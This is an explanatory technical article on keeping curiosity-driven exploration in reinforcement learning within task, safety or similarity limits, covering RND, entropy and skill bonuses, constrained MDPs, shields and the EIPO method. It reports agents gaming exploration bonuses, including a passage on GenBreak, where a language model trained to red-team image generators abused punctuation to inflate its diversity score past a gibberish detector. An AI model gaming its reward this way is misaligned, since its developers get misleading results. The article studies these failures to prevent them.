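# Constrained intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning: keeping curiosity-driven exploration within safety or similarity bounds

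## What are intrinsic rewards, and what does it mean to constrain them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Intrinsic motivation is an additional reward that the program computes internally, usually for encountering something new. This reward keeps the program exploring when rewards for its task are rare, but it can also lead the program to do things that nobody wanted. Constrained intrinsic motivation methods limit how much task performance, safety or realism the program may give up for novelty. Researchers developed these methods on simulated robots and video games, and now also apply them to language models.

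### Agent, reward and return in a small maze

In a five-by-five maze with a start, an exit and a pit in one cell, the agent is the program that moves through the maze. Its state s is the cell it occupies, and its action a is a move up, down, left or right. After each move, the agent observes its new state and receives a single number, the reward r. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses these letters, as does most of the field, and writes π for the policy, the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Before any learning, the policy might give every move a probability of one quarter.

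The extrinsic reward measures the task itself. In the maze it is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. Falling into the pit costs nothing in reward; the agent climbs out and goes on. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with a discount on the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an exit on the tenth move contributes 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return at the start, and an exit on the twentieth move contributes about 0.14, so the best policy takes the shorter route. A problem like this is called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, rewards and a discount factor, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

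### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

An agent that has never received a reward can't tell which policies are better, because every attempt, or episode, has had a return of zero. Suppose that a single shortest route of ten moves leads to the exit, and that each episode ends after ten moves. An agent that moves at random then succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million episodes. In a larger maze, with the exit twenty moves away and episodes of twenty moves, it succeeds about once in a trillion. Longer episodes improve the odds, but a random walk spends much of its time revisiting the same cells.

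Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, studied a well-known case of this, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. In the hardest games of this kind, standard algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on a novelty bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their best agent, trained on both the game score and the bonus, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

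The common recipe is to add the two rewards at every step, with a weight on the intrinsic one, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same idea for a whole policy:

maximise J_E(d_π) + τJ_I(d_π)

Here d_π is the distribution of states that the policy π visits, with later visits discounted. J_E is the expected extrinsic reward under that distribution, J_I is a score for novelty or coverage, and τ is the bonus weight. At τ = 0 only the task counts. When τ is larger, the policy that maximises the sum may not be the best one for the task, and this bias is the reason for much of the work on constraints.

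### Three families of bonus

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents that first train without task reward, sorts intrinsic rewards into knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based types.

**Knowledge-based** bonuses are high where the agent's past experience is a poor guide. In the maze a simple count will do: if n(s) is the number of visits to cell s, a bonus of 1/√n(s) is worth 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails when the states are camera images, since hardly any image occurs twice. Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the observations that the agent has collected so far, and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for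 an observation x is the error that remains:

r_I(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The method works even though the target's output has no meaning of its own, because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. The error is therefore low for familiar observations and high for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit was lower when it had trained on more of them.

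RND predicts the output of a fixed random network rather than the next frame of the game because the next frame may be partly random, like static on a television. Some prediction error would then remain however long the predictor trained, and the agent would keep earning a bonus for watching the static. The target network's output is a fixed function of the observation, which removes that source of error. The drawback is that the bonus has arbitrary units. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the RND error is an unnormalised distance, not a visit count, and that the rate at which it shrinks with repeated visits depends on the details of training. This makes τ hard to choose. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns to keep its scale steady.

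**Data-based** bonuses aim at even coverage. The usual measure is state entropy:

H(d_π) = −Σ d_π(s) log d_π(s)

An agent that never leaves one cell of the maze has a state entropy of 0. One that divides its time equally among all 25 cells has the maximum, log 25, or about 3.22. With images nobody can list the states, so Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, estimate the entropy from distances. An encoder network turns each state into a short vector v, and the bonus grows with the average distance from v to its k nearest neighbours v₁, …, v_k in a sample of the agent's stored experience:

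r_I(s) = log(1 + (1/k) Σ ‖v − v_j‖)

The bonus is near zero for a state in a crowded region, where its neighbours are close, and large for a state far from everything else in the sample.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish these two families by which policies' visits they count. Knowledge-based bonuses compare a state with the policy cover, which is the weighted mixture of states visited by all earlier versions of the policy. The cover is ρ(s) = α₁d₁(s) + α₂d₂(s) + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the state distributions of the successive versions and the weights α sum to 1. Data-based bonuses concern only the latest policy's coverage. If early versions entered a cell a thousand times and the current version never enters it, the cell's knowledge-based bonus is small, but a visit there would still raise the current policy's state entropy.

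**Competence-based** bonuses serve to learn skills. A skill is a behaviour that an input code z selects, and the agent learns it without task reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, a method known by its initials as DIAYN, draw a code at random at the start of each episode and give it to the policy along with the state. A second network, the discriminator q, tries to guess the code from the states that the agent visits. The bonus is

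r_I(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that code. With four equally likely codes, a discriminator that is certain of the right one yields a bonus of log 4, about 1.39, and one that guesses blindly yields 0. Four skills that each keep to their own corner of the maze would do very well. On average the bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between state and skill,

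I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z | s)

which is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Eysenbach and colleagues noticed the weak point themselves: a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart, so a high score does not mean that the skills do anything very different. Their remedy is to make each skill act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

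All three families measure a stand-in for useful exploration, and an agent can maximise the stand-in without exploring usefully. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between "inspection" and "play". Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play keeps the display on, where it shows random digits and colours following a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximises a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more always chooses play, and so does one that maximises the surprise of its observations. In other small examples, the policies with the highest state entropy settle in an uninformative random state, and the best DIAYN policies look at the one unknown fact at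 most half of the time.

These cases are purpose-built and concern perfect maximisers, not trained networks. Some bonuses also pass the test, since several undiscounted bonuses that track changes in the agent's beliefs favour every real gain in information when there are finitely many possible worlds. The result is still a useful warning about constraints, because a smaller τ weakens a bonus's influence without making the bonus a better measure.

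### Measuring distance and setting a limit

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence D_KL(P‖Q) is zero when the policies P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose Q picks each of four moves with probability one quarter, and P always goes right. Then D_KL(P‖Q) is log 4, about 1.39, but D_KL(Q‖P) is infinite because Q sometimes makes moves that P never makes.

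Several of the earlier quantities can be written in terms of KL divergence. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. State entropy in the maze equals log 25 minus the divergence of d_π from a uniform distribution over the cells, so maximising entropy minimises that divergence. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) can either spread the agent's visits evenly or make them match any distribution Q the designer supplies, by minimising D_KL(d_π‖Q). Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats several established accounts of intrinsic motivation as forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent seeks variety subject to some condition such as control over outcomes.

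The standard way to write down a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to the MDP a cost c(s, a), separate from the reward, and a threshold ξ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give its most popular form:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

V_r is the expected return, and V_c is the expected discounted sum of costs. If each fall into the maze's pit has a cost of 1 and ξ = 0.1, then, ignoring the discount, the agent may fall at most once every ten episodes on average.

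A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into something that ordinary learning algorithms can handle. It acts as an adjustable price on the cost:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − ξ)

The learning algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on L at the current price, and then it moves the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − ξ))

Here η is a step size. Suppose η is 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the agent falls 0.5 times per episode. This exceeds the limit of 0.1 by 0.4, so λ rises to 0.2. If the agent then falls 0.3 times per episode, λ rises again, to 0.3. When the rate drops to 0.05, it is below the limit, so λ decreases to 0.275.

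### Five ways to bound curiosity

| Way | In the maze | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Subtract 0.5 for every fall | Nothing outright; it discourages falls on average |
| Threshold constraint | At most one fall in ten episodes | Average behaviour |
| Filter on actions | Block moves that risk the pit | Every step, including those during training |
| Bonus that cannot change the best policy | Make the bonus add up to the same total on every route | The final policy |
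| Closeness to reference behaviour | Stay near the habits of a known careful walker | Average departure from the reference |

**A fixed penalty** is the easiest constraint to add and the least definite. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that it is often the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable, because its weight sets a trade-off rather than a limit. In their small example, no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. A fixed penalty replaces the limit with an extra term, so the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, which respects the limit but leaves cos x at 1, higher than necessary.

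Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several full training runs. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven to find an acceptable weight in a test where a neural network had to drop half of its parameters. They accept fixed penalties for soft preferences, and for convex problems where the right weight is known. The multiplier method also needed care on the cosine problem, where it found the answer only with a damped update rule, which is more elaborate than the simple one above.

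**A threshold constraint** sets a limit directly, but usually on an average. Over 100 episodes, an agent that falls once in each of ten episodes has the same average cost as an agent that falls ten times in a single episode, but their chances of falling at all in a given episode are 10% and 1%. A limit on expected cost is therefore not equivalent to a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe states, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. Wachi and colleagues describe stricter forms, including one in which the cost must stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1, even during learning. An ordinary multiplier doesn't guarantee this, because it typically starts at zero and rises only while the agent is breaking the limit, so early violations are part of how the method works. Threshold constraints can also apply to quantities other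 than danger. Zheng and colleagues constrain the task reward, letting the agent pursue novelty only if the task reward does not fall.

**A filter on actions**, or shield, works at every step. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training from a formal safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. A good shield has to look ahead, since a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in a grid world where the agent can slip and some cells contain lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. With shields that tolerated a small risk, it broke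 the rule only a few times and reached high reward early.

The guarantee holds only if the model used by Alshiekh and colleagues, which may be rough, allows for everything that the real environment can do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing a complete model by having their system learn to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Training became considerably safer in their navigation tests, though a learned estimate gives weaker assurance than a proof.

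**A bonus that cannot change the best policy** is meant to keep the agent from chasing novelty after it has found the exit. A bonus alters the reward function, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent one may bias the trained policy. The paper proposes a bonus that fades to zero as the agent comes to understand its surroundings. Potential-based reward shaping is stricter. The designer gives every cell s a number Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, the bonuses on any route from start to exit add up to Φ(exit) − Φ(start). Because this total is the same for every route, the bonus cannot make a worse route look better. It can still guide the agent along the way, but it does not keep the agent out of the pit while it learns.

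**Closeness to reference behaviour** limits how far the agent may drift from a policy that people already know, often measured by D_KL(π‖π_ref) averaged over states. When developers tune a language model, the reference is usually the model before tuning. The limit is relative to the reference, so if the reference policy falls into the pit in half of its episodes, an agent that stays close to it may do the same. How firm the limit is depends on whether the designer imposes the divergence as a fixed penalty or as a threshold constraint. If the reference gives a move zero probability, however, any policy that makes the move has an infinite divergence in that state, so the limit works like a filter for that move.

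## What goes wrong when curiosity has no bounds?

An agent with an unbounded curiosity bonus can drift away from what its designers wanted in four ways. It can neglect its task because novelty yields more reward, damage itself or the system it works in, find things that are new but useless, or behave in ways no real robot or user would. Several of these problems may occur in one run, but fixing one often doesn't fix the others. For example, an agent that never gives up task reward for novelty may still fall over.

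### Distraction from the task

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. A corridor on one side yields 3 units of bonus and no task reward. The goal on the other side yields 1 unit of task reward and 0.5 units of bonus. The corridor is then worth 3τ and the goal 1 + 0.5τ, so the agent prefers the corridor when

3τ > 1 + 0.5τ

which happens once τ exceeds 0.4. At τ = 0.2 the totals are 0.6 and 1.1, and the agent goes to the goal. At τ = 1 they are 3 and 1.5, and it goes down the corridor.

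The distraction is temporary if the corridor becomes familiar. With a bonus of 3/√n on the nth visit and τ = 1, the corridor is worth 1.5 by the fourth visit, the same as the goal, and less after that. The distraction lasts if the corridor keeps producing novelty. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map of this kind, with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom where objects moved to random places at the start of every episode. An agent trained on the task reward plus an RND bonus did worse at the task than one trained on the task reward alone.

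A smaller τ would correct the agent's choice at the fork, but it could make another agent miss a larger reward. In a second maze, the agent has already found a reward of 0.6 near the start. An unexplored wing offers 1 unit of bonus and has an undiscovered reward of 5 at its far end. The agent enters the wing only if τ exceeds 0.6. The first maze needs a τ below 0.4, so no single value works in both. The threshold also depends on the reward scale. If the designer of the first maze had scored the goal as 10 instead of 1, the threshold would have been 4.

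Chen and colleagues found the same problem on 61 Atari games. With one τ for all of them, the probability that an RND agent outscored a task-only agent was 0.49, about chance. They then tried several weights on a handful of games. Making the bonus about as large as the game's own rewards helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. *James Bond* is considered easy to explore, yet a large bonus did better there than a small one, so the best weight was also hard to guess. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still typically fix the weight and tune it by hand, although the right balance may change between stages of training and even between states.

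### One benchmark, many games

Much of the early case for bonuses rested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and researchers often compared agents that differed in learning algorithm and training time as well as bonus. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed those differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames per game. The bonuses were pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar images; a "curiosity module", which rewards errors in predicting the next observation; and RND. For comparison, they also ran ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε.

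Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then used the same settings on five other games known for hard exploration and a set of mostly easy ones. The bonuses clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where ε-greedy did poorly and the bonus methods consistently reached 2,500 points. An older pseudo-count method reached 5,000, as good as the newer bonuses.

The advantage did not carry over to other games. The bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy on five of the six hard games and much worse on the sixth, *Gravitar*. On the easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy everywhere except in *Seaquest*. RND and the curiosity module matched ε-greedy on the easy games, so most of the harm came from pseudo-counts.

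The benchmark is a little unfair to RND, because Ali Taïga and colleagues used its bonus without the original method's other techniques, and other researchers were already training agents about ten times as long. It is still a good test of choosing τ on one game and keeping it for the rest.

Newer studies still find that curiosity bonuses can distract agents from the task. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) reports that RND and the curiosity module can hinder learning when the task already gives frequent rewards. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, found that distraction can occur even when the total bonus is capped. Metoyer's agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. They received a bonus, capped at about 0.64 units per episode, for satisfying four "needs"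 (seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them and opening doors).

Averaged over training, agents with the bonus succeeded in 83% of episodes, against 29% for agents with the task reward alone. Metoyer then added a free action, pressing a button, that satisfied all four needs at once, and average success fell to 14%. An agent could now collect almost the whole bonus on its first step without going near the key, so the bonus no longer guided it to the door. By the end of training, agents pressed the button on only about 8% of steps, less often than a random policy would, but their behaviour remained close to random.

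### The noisy TV

Television static can outweigh a task reward even at a very small τ, because some prediction error always remains. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random at every step. The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99), or 25 units of bonus. If the alternative is a goal that yields 1 unit of task reward and ends the episode, watching the screen is worth more once τ exceeds 0.04, a tenth of the corridor's threshold.

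*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the "noisy TV" problem by placing a TV in a simulated maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal, which gave the only task reward. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With an added bonus for prediction error, they typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added the TV and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

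Burda and colleagues tried two ways of summarising the images before predicting them. One used a fixed random network, and the other learned features that help to identify the agent's last action, which should leave out anything the agent can't affect. The learned features didn't prevent the problem here because the agent held the remote control. The researchers had not noticed the problem in their experiments on games, and they built the maze to demonstrate it.

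RND is vulnerable to static even though it does not predict the next frame, because each burst is a new image on which its predictor has not trained. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) compared seven bonuses on the same underlying agent in three MiniGrid tasks. When they added random noise that the agent's actions could trigger, the agent almost stopped succeeding with five of the bonuses, including RND and Liu and Abbeel's nearest-neighbour bonus. The two that held up use an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and base the bonus on how much the predictions differ. On pure noise, the networks all learn to predict the same average, so their predictions barely differ and the bonus is small.

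Ensembles are not a complete cure. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call robust exploration under noise an open problem. They tested several bonuses in a simulated car task where one action replaced the true observation with random numbers, and measured how much of the state space each agent covered:

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
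| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The learning-progress bonus, Hou and colleagues' own method, rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so noise that the predictor can't learn earns no reward on average. It explored less than the ensemble in the clean version of the task and slightly more in the noisy one.

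In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, an agent that maximises surprise prefers the random display at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so giving more weight to future rewards does not help.

### Damage to robots and software

Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-game signal from their agents, so that dying was just another event. The agents mostly avoided dying anyway. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict, so it earned them little curiosity reward.

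This is unlikely to carry over to a robot, because a robot that falls ends up in an unfamiliar position, possibly broken, rather than back at a familiar starting point. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a system for learning skills on real robots. It gives falling as an example of a skill that can damage the robot, and adds a safety constraint to prevent it. According to *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), skill-discovery methods may also teach simulated robots to trip, roll over or walk into pitfalls. *SLAC* (2025) warns of irreversible damage if a robot learns skills with no safety term in its objective, so it trains the skills in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and large or abrupt movements.

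Curious agents can also break software. When Burda and colleagues let them control both paddles in the video game *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began changing the background colour at random and stopped responding to the agents' actions.

### Useless novelty and unrealistic behaviour

An agent can visit many states safely and still achieve little. In one noisy-TV test, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with a goal-directed agent. The RND agent visited 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the goal-directed agent, but many of those states differed only in what the TV displayed. It also spent roughly two to four times as long in the TV room as the goal-directed agent. This much wasted effort need not ruin the task, since the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by only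 about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent.

Joseph and colleagues likewise found that high state entropy did not predict success. The two bonuses that spread visits most evenly in their MiniGrid tests gave a clear advantage in only one case, a maze where even coverage suited the task. In a button puzzle, an agent with Liu and Abbeel's bonus reached about as many configurations as one with the *CIG* bonus, but made roughly ten times as many button presses.

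In skill discovery, a robot can also learn many distinguishable poses without learning to walk. In language-model training, a bonus for unusual answers could encourage many different wrong ones, so *ExTra* (2026) gives its novelty bonus only to correct answers.

Unrealistic behaviour is a separate problem because it can score well on the task. *GenBreak* (2025) trained a language model to write varied prompts that expose failures in image generators. After long training, the model began to abuse punctuation to make its prompts more diverse, and a gibberish detector failed to catch this. Even if such a prompt exposes a real failure, developers may learn little from it about what ordinary users will encounter.

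### Is it enough to let the bonus fade?

A natural response is to start with a large τ and reduce it during training. If τ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the agent at the fork prefers the corridor for the first 600,000 steps and the goal after that.

There is good evidence that fading the curiosity bonus helps. Chen and colleagues found that RND with a fading bonus outperformed ordinary RND across Atari games. *CDE* (2025) describes decay as crucial in language-model training. The best of the four schedules it compares kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly.

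*ICPO* (2025), also on language models, found instead that the best schedule raised the weight gradually early in training before lowering it. Schedules without this warm-up led to too much exploration at the start. Both results may be right, since the two methods use different bonuses, but a designer who replaces a fixed τ with a schedule still has to choose the schedule.

A bad schedule for intrinsic rewards can be worse than having no intrinsic rewards. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four search algorithms to find time-varying weights for three intrinsic rewards. On one MiniGrid task, all four resulting schedules beat the task reward alone, one only barely. On another, two of them had a mean return of 0.266, against 0.871 for the task reward alone, and earned nothing in seven of ten runs.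 The weights could rise as well as fall, so the result doesn't directly test decay. The search also scored each candidate on a single random seed, which probably made it easy to select a schedule that was just lucky.

Decaying the bonus also assumes that the need for exploration falls over time. If the agent needs two million steps to find the exit and the bonus is gone after one million, it goes back to searching at random. Chen and colleagues' method, which uses a constraint instead of a timetable, did better than decay overall. In the Atari game *Carnival*, its score jumped late in training when it shifted weight back towards the bonus.

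Even with a well-timed schedule, the agent still gets more reward from static than from a familiar room while τ is large. The bonus is also strongest at the beginning, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous, and lowering τ later can't undo damage to a robot. No exploration rule can prevent every accident if the agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. Likewise, an agent that picks the display in the alarm example can't go back for the answer once its bonus has faded.

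Decaying the curiosity bonus helps least when there is no task reward to take over. A robot that learns skills before it is given a task has no reward to learn from once τ = 0. A model that searches for failures has a task reward, but without a bonus for variety it can earn that reward by repeating the first successful prompt.

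## How can a constraint keep curiosity from costing task reward?

If there is a task reward, a designer can put the constraint on that reward and let the agent be as curious as the constraint allows. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual approach, adding a weighted bonus, is a softened version of a constrained problem that sets the level of exploration instead. A fixed τ therefore encourages some novelty but doesn't limit how much task reward the agent gives up for it.

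Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) and Constrained Intrinsic Motivation (CIM) both limit how much task reward the agent loses to curiosity. They use a multiplier λ to change the weight of the curiosity bonus during training. EIPO compares the curious agent with an agent that has no bonus, while CIM compares the agent with its own best result so far.

### EIPO's optimality constraint

Chen and colleagues start from the usual mixed objective and add a requirement, which they call the extrinsic optimality constraint:

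maximise J_E(π) + τJ_I(π) subject to J_E(π) = max J_E

The right-hand side is the highest task return that any policy can achieve, so "equal to" means the same as "at least" here. Taken literally, the constraint means that the bonus can affect only the choice among policies that achieve this maximum.

Nobody knows the highest possible return in advance, so EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy π_M learns from task reward plus bonus. The task-only policy π_E learns from task reward alone, and its return stands in for the unknown maximum. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the problem becomes

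min over λ ≥ 0, max over π_M: J_E(π_M) + τJ_I(π_M) + λ(J_E(π_M) − max over π_E of J_E(π_E))

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negative. Collecting the two J_E(π_M) terms then gives the min-max form that EIPO works with:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π_M, min over π_E: (1 + λ)J_E(π_M) + τJ_I(π_M) − λJ_E(π_E)

For a given λ, the mixed policy trains on the reward (1 + λ)r_E + τr_I. Only the ratio between the two parts matters for which policy is best, so the effective bonus weight is τ/(1 + λ). It equals τ when λ is 0, half of τ when λ is 1, and a tenth of τ when λ is 9. The multiplier itself follows the gap between the two policies' task returns:

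λ ← max(0, λ − η(J_E(π_M) − J_E(π_E)))

λ rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more. A higher λ gives the bonus less weight.

In the earlier fork example, the agent chose the novel corridor over the goal whenever the bonus weight exceeded 0.4. Suppose τ = 1, λ starts at 0.5 and the step size η is 0.6. The effective weight is 0.67, so the mixed policy takes the corridor and earns no task reward, while the task-only policy earns 1. The first update raises λ to 1.1 and lowers the effective weight to 0.48, which is still above 0.4. The second raises λ to 1.7 and lowers the weight to 0.37, so the mixed policy goes to the goal. Both policies then earn 1, so λ stays at 1.7.

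In the maze with the unexplored wing, the weight had to exceed 0.6 to draw the agent away from a known reward of 0.6, so the same starting weight of 0.67 is enough to send it in. However, the mixed policy gets no reward until it finds the large one, so λ rises while it searches. At η = 0.6, a single update takes λ to 0.86 and the weight to 0.54, and the agent turns back. At η = 0.005, the step size that Chen and colleagues used, each update adds only 0.003, and the agent has 56 updates before it turns back. One starting value can therefore work in both mazes, which no fixed τ could do, but the step size limits how long the agent can search for the large reward.

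### Training two policies on one stream of data

Collecting separate experience for the mixed policy and the task-only policy would take more interaction with the environment, so EIPO lets each learn from the other's experience. In each stage, one policy acts and the other learns from what happens, and they swap roles between stages.

When a policy learns from another policy's experience, each action must be weighted to correct for the difference between the two. If the acting policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the learning policy would choose it with probability 0.3, the action gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. These weights are unreliable when the policies differ a lot. EIPO uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that clips the weights, here to between 0.9 and 1.1, so that a policy gains nothing by moving further from the other. This discourages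 the policies from becoming too different, which matters because the derivation assumes they are similar.

Sharing data also raises the task performance that the mixed policy has to match, which is set by the task-only policy. When curiosity leads the mixed policy to a new reward, the task-only policy can learn from the same experience and improve.

Chen and colleagues found that switching stages at every iteration hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough training in between. EIPO instead switches when its objective stops improving, and it updates λ only at the end of a stage in which the mixed policy is learning. The two policies share the layers that process images, which saves memory but lets training one damage the other. Each stage has an additional training objective to protect the policy that is not the main learner.

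### EIPO in the corridor and on Atari

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on their small corridor map. The agent saw a five-by-five patch around itself and earned 1 unit of task reward for every step it spent at the goal. EIPO did better on average over five runs than both the RND agent and the agent trained on task reward alone. The task-only agent came close, and may have scored lower because it missed the goal in some runs.

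In this test, λ fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the goal, and rose after about a million steps. The early fall is slightly surprising, because if neither policy has earned anything and the returns are exact, the gap is zero and λ shouldn't move. Occasional early visits to the goal or errors in the estimated gap could explain the fall.

The larger test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each game. Chen and colleagues report the probability that a run of one method outscores a run of another on the same game, counting a tie as half. Against training on task reward alone, this probability was 0.65 for EIPO (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67) and 0.49 for plain RND (0.46 to 0.52). Against RND with a decaying bonus, EIPO's probability was 0.59.

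The comparison with the decaying bonus is fairer because EIPO and the decaying version both rescaled the game's own rewards during training. Rescaling alone made RND slightly better, so it may account for some of the improvement from 0.49 to 0.65. The measure also leaves out the size of each win, so a method that often wins by a few points can look better than one that rarely wins but does so by a lot.

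In the six games where Chen and colleagues tried several values of the bonus weight τ, EIPO also outperformed RND even when RND's τ was tuned to each game. On simulated robots, EIPO matched the better of RND and task-only training, but those tasks have frequent rewards and the methods barely differed.

### Is it enough to keep the two policies similar?

Chen and colleagues used Decoupled-RND, an adaptation of an existing method, to test whether EIPO's advantage came mainly from keeping the two policies close together rather than from the constraint. Like EIPO, Decoupled-RND trains a mixed policy and a task-only policy. It subtracts the divergence D_KL(π_E‖π_M) from the mixed policy's objective and has no optimality constraint or λ.

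Decoupled-RND did no better against task-only training than RND with rescaled game rewards. Similarity alone was therefore not enough to produce EIPO's improvement.

The fork shows why a similarity penalty can leave an agent distracted. Suppose the task-only policy always goes to the goal, and the mixed policy takes the corridor with probability p. The divergence is then −log(1 − p). With τ = 1, the corridor is worth 3 and the goal 1.5, so the mixed policy maximises

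3p + 1.5(1 − p) + log(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 1/3, where the agent loses a third of its task reward. Training leaves it there because the penalty stays the same however much reward the agent loses. If both bonuses were twice as large, p would be 3/4. EIPO's λ would instead keep rising until the loss was gone.

Similarity can also hold an agent back when the task-only policy has learned nothing useful. That may be what happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Decoupled-RND scored zero. These are the mean scores on five of the games:

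| Game | Task reward only | RND | Decoupled-RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 0 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 42,300 | 50,798 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 9,964 | 4,929 |

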